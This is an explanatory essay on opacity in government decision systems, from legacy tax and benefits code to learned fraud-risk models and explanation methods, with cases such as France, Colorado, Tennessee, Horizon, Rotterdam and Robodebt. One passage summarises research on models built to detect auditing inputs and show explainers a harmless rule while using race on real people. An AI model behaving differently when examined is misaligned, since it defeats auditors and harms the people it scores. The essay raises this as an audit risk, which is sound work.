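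Prinsen and Naves (2023), presenting Amsterdam's work and the EU draft, argued that buyers could write duties from the proposed AI Act into contracts while politicians were still negotiating the law. But a purchasing officer may not know how to apply a clause copied from a law. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the 2025 update to the clauses "really minor" and complains that the commentary gives little help with applying them.

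This criticism is fair, and it bears on the worry that nobody will read what suppliers deliver. Arkansas officials could have received every document on the EU's list and filed them away unread. A clause can reduce that risk by making payment depend on a test that someone has to run, and by requiring funding for an independent examiner where the agency has no expert. It can't make officials take an interest in the result, but if the agency is allowed to publish the specification and the tests, a claimant's lawyer or a journalist can check them too.

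## Hand-written code that nobody can follow

A tester can check software against its specification when the specification is short, as Arkansas's 20-page flowchart was. Many government programs are hundreds of times longer, and programmers have been adding to them for decades. Such a program can be de facto inscrutable, meaning that the agency owns all the code and employs people who can read it, but still can't say what the program will do in a case nobody has tried.

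Hand-written code that nobody can follow differs from a technically inscrutable system because a programmer wrote each line for a reason. For example, a tax program might check whether a household has more than two children because the law treats larger families differently. The programmer may have left and nobody else may know the reason, but someone can often work it out from the law or the surrounding code.

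### One case, and every case

Suppose a program uses 60 yes-or-no answers, roughly as many answers as Arkansas's formula used. Each answer doubles the number of possible profiles, so there are 2^60 of them, or about 1.15 billion billion. A computer that checked a million profiles a second would need about 36,500 years to check them all. But someone who wants to know what happened to one claimant only has to follow one set of 60 answers.

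Testers don't usually need to try every profile. If the program consists of six modules that each use ten of the yes-or-no answers and never affect one another, they can test each module separately in 6 × 1,024, or 6,144, runs. They would need to try every profile only if any answer could change the effect of any other.

In old programs, the code that affects a decision is often spread across several places. Imagine that the office handling Anna's heating grant uses the scorecard, and that she lives in sheltered housing. Years ago, a programmer made the software record sheltered tenants as not living alone, to fix a letter that kept printing the wrong paragraph. The grant module reads the same field, so even with her income corrected, Anna now scores 5 points instead of 6 and the office refuses her. Someone could find the cause by following her case through the code, but not by reading only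 the grant module.

If a programmer leaves no note explaining an odd line of code, the next programmer has to guess whether it is a mistake or a requirement, and will probably leave it alone and add another exception. Retirements and old programming languages make this worse. COBOL, a business language from around 1960 that many governments still use, does things a younger programmer wouldn't expect, such as filling in a starting value for data that nobody has entered.

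### France's income tax, published but impossible to run

France computes income tax with rules written in M, a language the tax authority designed for itself in 1990. After repeated requests from the public, the authority published most of the rules, about 90,000 lines, but outsiders still couldn't reproduce anyone's official tax bill.

*A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) describes what was missing, starting with 35,000 lines of C. Some tax calculations involve several years' returns, which M couldn't handle. By 1995 the authority no longer had the expertise to extend M, so its programmers wrote C code that ran the M rules several times with different settings. The authority withheld this code because it feared attacks using malicious inputs.

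The second gap was the meaning of M. A blank box on a tax form counts as "undefined" rather than zero. In M, undefined plus 5 is 5, but undefined times 5 is undefined. If a rule tests whether an undefined number of children is greater than two, the whole rule is undefined. Programmers avoided this by writing "+ 0" after the variable, which turns a blank into a zero. A reader who deleted the "+ 0" as clutter would change what the rule does for households that left the box empty.

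Merigoux and colleagues took over a year to work out these conventions. They began by typing invented households into the authority's simplified online calculator and comparing the answers with their own. Once they had shown they were serious, officials let them into the building to read the existing compiler, the program that turns M into something a computer can run, provided they took nothing away. There they found the last oddities, including an unusual way of rounding. The software adds 0.50005 and drops the decimals, so 10.49996 becomes 11, whereas ordinary rounding gives 10. Readers have to guess the reason, which is probably to guard against tiny errors in computer arithmetic.

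They then wrote a new compiler, Mlang, and a small language to replace the withheld C code. Mlang produced the expected result in all 476 usable cases from the authority's own tests, which lawyers write by hand. The authority agreed to start moving its production system to Mlang.

The match is strong evidence that the team understood the program, but weaker evidence that the program follows the law. Officials hadn't shared the tests for bills adjusted after an audit, and the test suite covers a limited variety of households. The researchers used software to generate new test cases, which ran parts of the program that the lawyers' tests never reached.

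The French program was opaque because it was secret and because outsiders would have had to work out what M meant. Publishing the C code would have fixed only the first problem. Three researchers with access to the building did work out what M meant, and their tools made the program much easier to follow. The compiled rules come to 656,020 basic instructions, but for a household that reports only its marital status and salaries, Mlang could discard everything irrelevant and compute the tax with 553.

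### Colorado's wrong rules

Colorado started using a new computer system for food aid, Medicaid and other benefits in September 2004. The law professor Danielle Citron describes it in *Technological Due Process* (2008), an early and influential article on automated decisions by government. Over about two and a half years, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer based on income limits that weren't in the law. Another denied food aid to people with past drug convictions, which violated Colorado law. Caseworkers also had to ask applicants whether they were beggars.

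Citron's main point is that the programmers had made policy without anyone voting or commenting on it. They probably didn't intend to, since *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) concludes that wrong rules usually got into benefits systems through mistake or inattention. Anyone could have spotted a wrong rule in Colorado's system by comparing it with the relevant regulation, but checking them all was difficult because there were so many, covering several programmes that each had its own law.

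The system stayed hard to use. Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that a caseworker could need 80 screens to process one moderately complex application. It also reports that Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 over errors in food aid. According to Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025), a campaign document, the state has paid the consulting firm Deloitte between $30 million and $50 million a year since 2018 to maintain and update the system. A measure from the Colorado General Assembly now calls for modular replacements built on published standards. If the modules are independent, the number of test runs needed will be closer to the 6,144 than to the billion billion.

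### Tennessee's merged families

Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, began using a new eligibility system statewide in 2019. Deloitte built it, and Gizmodo puts the cost, including other contractors' work, at more than $400 million. The system applies written rules to decide which of dozens of categories a person fits, often overnight and with no official involved. It also uses if-then statements to assemble the decision letters.

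In August 2024 Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee ruled in *A.M.C. v. Smith* that TennCare had broken Medicaid law, disability law and the constitutional guarantee of due process. The ruling describes what happened to several families.

Michael Hill qualified for cover as an adult who had been disabled since childhood, a category for which the state must ignore his Social Security income. When officials moved his records into the new system, it put him in a neighbouring category, for which the state ignores only part of that income. The software calculated that the rest was over the limit and began to end his cover. It should have detected that he still qualified under the correct category. A legal charity told the agency which category was correct in June 2019, but the agency didn't accept this until April 2020.

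DiJuana Davis's family had the same case number in the old system as another family, so the new system merged them and sent her letters to the wrong address. When she didn't answer letters she had never received, the software ended coverage for her and her five children, and she couldn't have an operation that TennCare had already approved. The agency had no way of knowing which other families it had mixed up, and it waited for them to appeal or apply again.

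This last detail is the closest thing in the ruling to de facto inscrutability, and it concerns the records more than the code. Most of the other faults were easy to understand once somebody looked. For several months, the software failed to load the facts it needed to recognise certain disabled people. Staff could find some of those facts elsewhere in the system, but didn't always look. The agency's management was at fault as well as its code. The National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal court* quotes Crenshaw as writing that TennCare "sat on its hands for months before it fixed system-wide errors".

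The letters hid the errors from the people affected. In them, TennCare said it had considered other kinds of coverage, so Hill's sister assumed it had checked the right category. Over 179,000 people received a letter that cited 95 pages of regulations instead of the rule that applied to them. About 25 states use similar Deloitte systems, according to WPLN, a Nashville radio station.

### Horizon: what nobody understood and what Fujitsu knew

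Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office. When it showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office demanded repayment from the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and often prosecuted. Horizon didn't decide anyone's guilt, but courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on its figures.

A group of 555 subpostmasters sued, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls. The court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the bugs and the years in which they affected branches. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), barristers who had acted for the subpostmasters, stress in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* how poorly the Post Office's evidence withstood scrutiny.

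Some of Horizon's faults were hard for anyone to understand. The system had to keep accounts consistent across several counters in a branch and a distant data centre, and the original version used another company's messaging software. A fault in that software could stop counters in the same branch from sharing their transactions, which left the accounts wrong. Fujitsu's support staff saw the effects for years before the other company fixed the cause. When the support staff couldn't explain a shortfall, they sometimes blamed it on the subpostmaster.

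But Fujitsu knew a great deal that it and the Post Office didn't tell the people accused. It kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office resisted disclosing in the lawsuit. Notes from a 2010 meeting between the two organisations describe a bug that had hidden discrepancies at dozens of branches, and include a warning that publicity could damage confidence in Horizon and affect court cases. Fujitsu staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely, sometimes without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office denied for years that anyone could do this. Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, concluded in the first volume of his report in July 2025 that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon was capable of error.

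English law made this secrecy more damaging. Until 2000, prosecutors relying on computer records in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless someone produces evidence that it doesn't. A subpostmaster therefore needed evidence of a bug, and most of that evidence was in Fujitsu's log. The presumption is reasonable for a cash machine whose errors the customer can see.

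Horizon is therefore mainly a case of institutional secrecy. A defendant given the log and the meeting notes could have challenged the figures without understanding the whole system. Complexity mattered mostly because it made the denials easier to believe, including for some of the people who made them.

### Language models and old code

Large language models can explain COBOL in English or translate it into a modern language. If they did this reliably, code that is inscrutable in practice would become much easier to understand. In 2026, several teams measured how reliable the models are, mostly on translation, where a tester can run both programs and compare the results.

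| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entin, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SEDCoT* | COBOL to C, 319 short programs | Unaided models matched the original on 29% to 39% of test inputs, and the best method on 58% to 72% |
| Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *COBOL-Coder* | Short exercises, COBOL to Java and back | A specialised model solved 84% at the first attempt, but 35% in the other direction |
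| Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026), in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* | 12 features of a company's Visual Basic 6 system to C# | 70% of rules and database operations preserved |
| *ScarfBench* (2026) | 204 moves of Java applications between frameworks | The best run passed 15% of tests, and only one task gave a fully equivalent program |

These figures can't be compared with one another. Entin and colleagues used small, older models and deliberately awkward inputs, including unprintable characters, so their results are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. *ScarfBench* involves no old language, which suggests that old languages are only part of the difficulty.

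The study by Alves and colleagues is the most informative for a government, because one of them maintains the system they studied and could list what it was supposed to do. They gave each feature to Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, once and without help. The model preserved 92% of the listed rules and operations in simple features but only 47% in complex ones. The experiment cost $50.29 and took about an hour.

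Of the 100 failures, 94 were omissions and six were things the model did wrong. In one feature, the old program emailed a manager when a purchase needed approval and held the request until the manager replied. The new program left out the email and let every request through. Omissions like this are dangerous because the remaining code looks clean and complete. A translation of Arkansas's formula that left out one medical condition would look much the same as a correct one. This was a single attempt without review, though, and a team that corrected the model's mistakes would presumably do better.

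Errors in explanations of code are harder to measure. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) points out that old COBOL often has no reliable documentation to compare a new explanation with. In *LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation* (2026), other models did all the grading, with no check by a human expert. Researchers also lack realistic code to practise on, since agencies rarely publish theirs. *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) had an AI system write COBOL and then deliberately degrade it, but experienced reviewers still found the result too clean to pass for industrial code.

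One answer is to use the old program as the standard. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and treats any difference in output as a fault in the new one. *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (2026) generates such inputs when documents and test data are missing. This is a sensible way to catch omissions, but a perfect translation of Colorado's system would have kept all 900 wrong rules, so somebody would still have to compare the rules with the law.

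### Is it as opaque as a neural network?

Nobody can predict everything that an old benefits system or a neural network will do, and either can produce a refusal that the official at the desk can't explain. People who have fought with an old benefits system may see no difference between the two, but hand-written code still allows several things that a neural network doesn't.

| Task | What it takes with hand-written code | With a neural network |
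|---|---|---|
| Trace one case | Part of a day in Arkansas, once an expert had the rules and the answers | Anyone can repeat the arithmetic, but the steps have no agreed meaning |
| Step through the program as it runs | A working copy and someone who knows the language | Possible, with the same problem |
| Rewrite it | In France, over a year to work out the language, plus a compiler of about 9,000 lines | Developers can train a replacement, but it needn't work the same way |
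| Prove something about it | An exact definition of the language and a proof that a computer can check | Mostly practical for small networks or narrow claims |

Tracing is much more useful with hand-written code because the steps have names. Each variable in the French program has a description that links it to the tax form. Someone who traces a case through the program and finds a strange number can see what it is supposed to represent, look up the law and say whether it is wrong.

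Proof is the most powerful item in the table but the most limited in practice. Merigoux and colleagues proved that a well-formed set of M rules always produces either a value or an error message. Their proof covers every possible household, which testing could not do, but it doesn't show that the value is the right amount of tax. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes proving the tax program correct as the project's eventual aim, but someone would first have to state the law in a form that a computer can check. Merigoux and colleagues admit that a century of work has produced no systematic way to do that.

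The claim that old code is just as opaque is therefore wrong for experts with time and access, but closer to the truth for claimants. Davis had no compiler researchers to help her, and a rewrite that takes years would have come too late for her operation. She needed someone to trace her case before the software ended her family's cover. An agency that can't trace a case in time should keep paying benefits until it can.

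## What remains unreadable in a learned model

A reader may be unable to say why a learned model ranks one person above another, even after checking a computer printout of every step from the facts it uses to the score, and even when those facts have familiar names, such as age or days at an address. In practice, this inability to explain the ranking is technical inscrutability, Burrell's third kind of opacity.

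### Anna's score from three trees

Rotterdam used a gradient boosting machine to choose which people on welfare to investigate for fraud. This kind of model adds up the results of many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions ending in a number. The fitting procedure builds one tree from past cases, measures its prediction errors, builds another tree to reduce them, and repeats.

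Suppose Anna's heating office has corrected her income and now pays her grant. The office also checks some recipients for overpayments. It uses three boosted trees to choose them and checks everyone who scores 0.60 or more. Anna has lived at her new address for nine months and has phoned the office three times this year about the mistake in her income.

| Tree | Answers | Value | Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
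| 1 | Under 12 months at address, lives alone | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 1 | Under 12 months at address, lives with others | +0.6 | |
| 1 | 12 months or more at address | −0.3 | |
| 2 | Income below €1,100, aged 65 or over | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | Income below €1,100, under 65 | +0.3 | |
| 2 | Income €1,100 or more | −0.2 | |
| 3 | Phoned more than twice, under 12 months at address | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | Phoned more than twice, 12 months or more at address | −0.4 | |
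| 3 | Phoned twice or less | −0.1 | |

Anna's values add up to 0.6. The sum starts from zero because half of the past checks in this example found an overpayment. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.6), where e is about 2.718, converts the sum to a score of 0.65, so the office checks her.

In the scorecard and the logistic regression, each fact about Anna had one entry that a reader could look up. In this model, the effect of phoning the office depends on how long someone has lived at their address. A call can therefore count differently for Anna than for her neighbour, who is the same age, has the same income and also lives alone, but moved in ten years ago.

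| | Phoned twice or less | Phoned more than twice |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Sum 0.0, score 0.50 | Sum 0.6, score 0.65 |
| Neighbour | Sum −0.5, score 0.38 | Sum −0.8, score 0.31 |

Phoning raises Anna's score and lowers her neighbour's. One guess is that people who have just moved phone about changes they forgot to report, while long-standing residents phone to keep their records up to date. But the fitting procedure picked the question only because it reduced errors on past cases. With three trees, a patient reader can at least list every combination and see the whole pattern.

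### Five hundred trees in Rotterdam

*Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) reports that Rotterdam's model had 500 trees with up to nine questions each, and drew on 315 variables. A website that runs the real model, *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, shows how little a single tree can contribute. In one tree, an invented person who had a child before the age of 17.5 and has lived at the same address for less than 4,550 days gets a value of 0.0066 after a few more questions. Adding that to Anna's sum would raise her score by less than 0.002. For another invented person, the site gives a score of 0.6661 and lists every step that led to it. The list has well over a hundred conditions, including that a social worker wrote more than 170.5 words about the person, and is almost useless as an explanation.

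Braun and colleagues, a team of journalists, asked governments across Europe for models like this one, and only Rotterdam handed one over. The city first released the training code, the list of variables and its own evaluations, then released the trained model after months of negotiation. Officials refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each variable instead. The journalists then found the real records, without names, in the source code of the file that displayed the charts.

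With the model and the records, the journalists could test the system without understanding its trees. They made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and ran the model on both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group, roughly the top tenth. When the journalists changed all the language variables together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be in that group as people with good Dutch.

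Comparing real groups can give a different result from changing one fact about each person. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists changed the data so that everyone had one child, and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Much of the over-representation therefore probably came from things that tend to go with being a parent, such as having been in a relationship.

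Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) follows an invented man who ranks 16,815th on a list of 30,000, where roughly everyone above 27,000 risks an investigation. Changing him to a woman moves him 4,542 places towards the cut-off. Adding two children, a recent separation and trouble paying bills takes her past it. Making the same changes in a different order could alter how many places each one adds, for the same reason that phoning affects Anna and her neighbour differently.

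The journalists couldn't try every combination of 315 variables, so they concentrated on a few typical profiles. They also couldn't tell whether the ranking was justified, because the city withheld the results of individual investigations. Those results would have shown whether flagged women had broken the rules more or less often than flagged men.

Youth raised scores more than any other characteristic. The explanation for this strange pattern was in the training data, which contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Nobody could have learned of this shortage by reading the trees, or found out what the code 0 meant in the variable for a person's language. About half the records had that code, and the city itself didn't know what it meant.

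### France, Sweden and the Dutch childcare benefit

France's family-benefits agency, Caf, has used logistic regression since 2010, so its scores have always been readable to anyone with the coefficients and variable names. According to Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*, the agency withheld the code, saying publication would undermine the fight against fraud. In December 2022 the commission that reviews such refusals accepted this argument only for the version in use.

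The campaigners' copies of the two retired versions had gaps, but the newspaper Le Monde later obtained both with every variable named. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes what the newspaper and its partner found in the version used from 2014 to 2020, which had 33 variables. They estimated that a score of about 0.6 would usually lead to a check. A family with a stable income averaged 0.33, while someone who worked and received disability benefit averaged 0.66. A claimant's score went down if they had emailed the agency in the last two months, up if their last email was three or four months old, and down again at five months. The agency never explained why this rule should hold, though the rule itself is easy to read.

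Caf's director confirmed to Le Monde that the agency had never audited its models for discrimination. Groups suing the agency have since obtained an internal 2025 study that they say acknowledged discriminatory effects, according to Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). Caf says it chose logistic regression again for its 2026 model to make it easier to understand, and dropped data on claimants' contacts with the agency. Five days after publishing that model's code, the agency was still defending the previous model's secrecy in court, as La Quadrature du Net pointed out to the judges.

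Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a learned model to select claims for investigation from parents who had stayed at home with a sick child. The agency refused to release the code or the variables, so outsiders couldn't establish how readable the model was. In 2024 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and its partners instead used data from the inspectorate that supervises the agency. The data covered about 6,000 people investigated in 2017, roughly a thousand of whom the agency had picked at random. The journalists found that the model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree. The data included the result of each investigation, so they could also compare how often the model wrongly selected members of each group. The Rotterdam team couldn't make that comparison, even with a complete model.

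The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to pick out childcare-benefit applications that might be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) treats it as a self-learning "black box", but outsiders have never been able to test the model. The authority didn't tell parents why it had selected them, and even the officials who reviewed the applications didn't see the reasons for a high score. The Dutch data-protection regulator could demand documents, and in 2020 it found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national, and that this was discriminatory. The list of variables was enough to reach that finding without interpreting the model. The scandal involved more than the model, and Braun and colleagues note that the extent of the model's role in choosing parents for investigation remains unclear.

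Secrecy was the first barrier in all four cases. In France it was almost the only one, and in Sweden and the Dutch childcare case outsiders never got far enough to find out whether there was another. Rotterdam was the only case where outsiders got past the secrecy and found a model that was still hard to read.

We can't tell how common this is from four cases that became public controversies. Veale (2017) found in *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity* that the 27 people he interviewed about public-sector models didn't raise trade secrecy as a problem, since agencies had often built the models themselves or kept the rights. The British and Dutch prison services published the weights of their reoffending models. But in the United States, Feathers (2023) reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that a privacy group obtained contracts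 requiring validation tests of a fraud-detection product, and that agencies then refused to release the results. Those results would be useful even if nobody could read the model.

### Explaining a model after the fact

Researchers have developed methods for explaining an unreadable model's predictions without replacing the model. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a person's file, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula that roughly matches the results for files similar to that person's. SHAP divides the difference between a person's result and a baseline among the facts in the file. It adds the facts in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result.

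Anna's case is small enough to work out by hand. The baseline is her neighbour when he has phoned twice or less, which gives a sum of −0.5. Anna's sum is 0.6, so the difference to divide between her recent move and her phone calls is 1.1. If the move is counted first, it adds 0.5 and the calls add 0.6. If the calls are counted first, they subtract 0.3 and the move adds 1.4. Averaging the two orders gives 0.95 for the move and 0.15 for the calls.

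An explanation based on these figures would lead Anna to think that her phone calls hardly mattered. Yet without them, her score would have been 0.50 and the office wouldn't have checked her. The SHAP values are calculated correctly, but they are averages, and Anna wants to know what would have kept her off the list. A counterfactual explanation would show her that, but not that the same calls would have lowered her neighbour's score.

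Different explanation methods can also give different accounts of the same prediction, so an agency could choose the one that reflects best on it. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that popular methods often disagree about which facts mattered most, and that practitioners have no principled way to choose between them.

A supplier could also build a model to mislead these methods. Both LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial files, which can look different from real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that used race to make predictions about real people but switched to a harmless rule for files that looked artificial. The explanations then often pointed to the harmless rule. There is no sign that any of the agencies above did this, but an auditor who has only the explanations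 can't rule it out.

These methods are still useful to developers looking for faults, who can follow up a surprising result with other tests. Their results are much less suitable as the official reason for a decision about someone's benefits.

### Models that people can read from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks agencies shouldn't use unreadable models for such decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation of an unreadable model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it.

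Rudin's alternative is to have the optimisation procedure search only among models that people can read. One such model predicts that a defendant will be rearrested within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS. The model treats young men differently from young women, which many people would object to, but they can see this and argue about it.

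Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. She argues that for tabular data with meaningful variables, there is often little difference. Many different models usually fit such data about equally well, so there is a good chance that one is simple. Her argument is weaker for photographs or free text, where the most accurate models are usually neural networks.

The best evidence from social policy supports her. Salganik and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*, asked 160 research teams to predict outcomes such as eviction and a parent losing a job, using nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 American families. Even the best entries were only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables. Rotterdam's evaluation is consistent with this, since it found that the city's 315-variable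 model was only 50% better than choosing people at random. But the evaluation doesn't show that a simpler model would have done as well, because that would require testing both on the same files.

Some builders have simplified their models voluntarily. A contractor scoring gang members for a police force told Veale and colleagues that he had cut 18,000 variables to 8. He and the police had agreed beforehand on a target of about 75% accuracy, so nobody could demand a more complicated model to gain another percentage point. But a small gain can matter to an agency that handles millions of cases, so it should measure the difference in accuracy between simple and complex models rather than assume there isn't one.

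Readable models don't always help the people who read them. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understood models in two areas of public policy. People sometimes understood an unreadable model with an explanation about as well as one designed to be readable. That finding is a good reason to test a model on its intended readers, but it doesn't answer Rudin's point that the explanation of an unreadable model may be false.

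Amsterdam roughly followed Rudin's advice when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports describes it as an explainable boosting machine with 15 variables, none of which explicitly referred to gender or racial background. Fitting this kind of model also involves small trees, but each tree normally uses only one variable. All the trees for a variable combine into a single curve that anyone can plot. Any tree that combined Anna's phone calls with her move would have to go into a separate chart for that pair of variables.

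The city found that an early version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, and reweighted the training data to correct this. In a live pilot in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, so the city abandoned it.

Smart Check is evidence that a readable model can still fail, which Rudin wouldn't dispute. Its readability didn't obviously cause the failure. The 15 curves showed how each fact changed a score, but they couldn't show who would apply during the pilot or which of them would turn out to be entitled. The city discovered the problem by comparing flags with results, as it would have had to do with a hard-to-read model made of 500 trees.

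### A French limit on what officials can't explain

In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council upheld, on several conditions, a law that allowed public bodies to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The body responsible must have enough command of the algorithm and its changes to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules therefore can't be the sole basis for a decision unless that body controls and approves the changes. A public body also can't rely solely on an algorithm if explaining how it works would breach a protected secret.

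The ruling deals with both secrecy and inscrutability, but it doesn't cover most of the systems that have caused trouble. Caf fixes its model for several years at a time, and its inspectors make the formal decisions. Rotterdam's staff retrained their model once a year, so it didn't revise itself, and the city used it to choose whom to investigate rather than to decide their benefits. If a French agency used a fixed model with 500 trees to refuse benefits automatically, the ban on self-revising rules wouldn't apply, but the agency would probably still have to explain each case in detail. A list of a hundred conditions might not satisfy that duty.

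### Officials can't read their own minds

Defenders of learned models can reply that officials are no easier to read. A caseworker who finds an applicant suspicious may not know why, and may invent a respectable reason afterwards. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) argues that people often demand more of algorithms than of human decision-makers. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) also trace biased norms in Rotterdam's welfare practice to before the city had an algorithm.

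A model is in one respect much easier to examine than a caseworker, and an auditor looking for discrimination may well prefer it. Braun and colleagues could change thousands of people from men to women in the data and see exactly how the scores moved. Nobody can run that experiment on a caseworker, who would notice the repeated files and might decide the same case differently on another day.

But someone contesting a decision needs a reason that a tribunal can check. If an official writes that a claimant hid a second bank account, the claimant can show that the account belongs to her sister, even if the official's real motive was dislike. A score of 0.6661 gives her no such claim to disprove. Officials can also understand information that a model's designers discarded. Rotterdam's model recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment in certain fields, so "shows desire to achieve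 results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results", though anyone reading the file would have noticed the difference.

The comparison therefore supports using a tested model to suggest which files to look at, provided an official then finds a reason in the file before reducing anyone's benefits. In the Dutch childcare system, officials reviewed the applications the model selected, but they weren't told what had produced the high score, so they couldn't check whether it was justified.

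## The steps between an error and its correction

If someone had told the Dutch officials why the risk model picked out a family, they could have checked the reason and cleared that family. But the model would have kept picking out other families for the same bad reason until someone with authority over it intervened. Anyone who expects agencies to fix readable systems sooner is therefore assuming that officials will act on the errors a readable system lets them find. The argument's premises are as follows.

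1. A skilled reader can understand a readable system.
2. Someone who understands a system can show where it is wrong.
3. Once someone has shown that a system is wrong, the agency stops it.

A skilled reader can, almost by definition, understand a readable system, but someone still has to hand over the text. Showing that the system is wrong also requires a standard to compare it with. Civio had one for Spain's electricity discount, but the plaintiffs in Idaho did not. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that agencies stop using a system once someone has shown a fault in it.

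Correction takes more steps than the three premises suggest. The table ends with repayment because people who have lost money are unlikely to think the matter is over until they get it back.

| Step | What a readable rule changes |
|---|---|
| Someone notices a wrong result | Little, since a wrong result can look like a right one |
| They get the rule and the data | Nothing |
| They understand the fault | A lot |
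| They prove that it affects other people | A lot if the fault is in the rule, little if it is in the data |
| They reach a person who can stop it | A little, because the fault fits in a short letter |
| That person acts | Nothing directly, though denying the fault gets harder |
| The agency repays people | Something, because staff can recalculate each case |

Suppose the rule for Anna's heating grant wrongly counts back payments as income. Someone who reads the rule and has seen her case can tell at once that everyone with a back payment is affected. To find this out with a learned model, somebody would have to run thousands of files through it, as the journalists did in Rotterdam. But if a clerk mistyped Anna's income, a readable rule won't help anyone find the other typing mistakes.

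### A false debt from one division

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, so recipients regularly reported their earnings to DHS. Employers reported pay to the tax office but didn't have to say when in the year a person had worked.

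A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later investigated the scheme. Its overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), says that DHS compared the two sets of figures by computer and asked people to explain any difference online. If they didn't reply, or just confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given.

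Suppose a man earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or $26,000 over 13 fortnights. He then loses his job, claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the tax year, and correctly reports that he is earning nothing. His employer has given the tax office only the yearly total. The software divides that total by 26 and treats him as having earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 when he had no job.

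For example, a simplified benefit might pay $600 a fortnight and fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. An income of $1,000 a fortnight would reduce it by $450. Over 13 fortnights, that produces a debt of $5,850 for someone who owes nothing, and the scheme's 10% penalty brings it to $6,435.

If his employer had reported the real dates, the software would have divided by 13 and calculated no debt. Averaging also gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. But Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the royal commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely for the many people who don't work standard full-time hours. He singled out students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

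This fault can be understood with simple division, but most people who received the debts couldn't follow it because DHS's notices didn't explain the calculation.

DHS had compared the same data for years before Robodebt, but staff treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for exact figures when needed. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 mismatches from three tax years with as little staff time as possible.

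### What officials knew, and when

According to LSJ, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in November 2014 that averaging didn't comply with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the scheme would need new legislation. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reports that DHS asked for legal advice three times in 2015 but never asked directly whether averaging was lawful.

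Members of the cabinet committee that approved the scheme in March 2015 could have understood averaging from a one-sentence explanation, but the submission they received didn't mention it and claimed that the way officials assessed income wouldn't change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing that submission.

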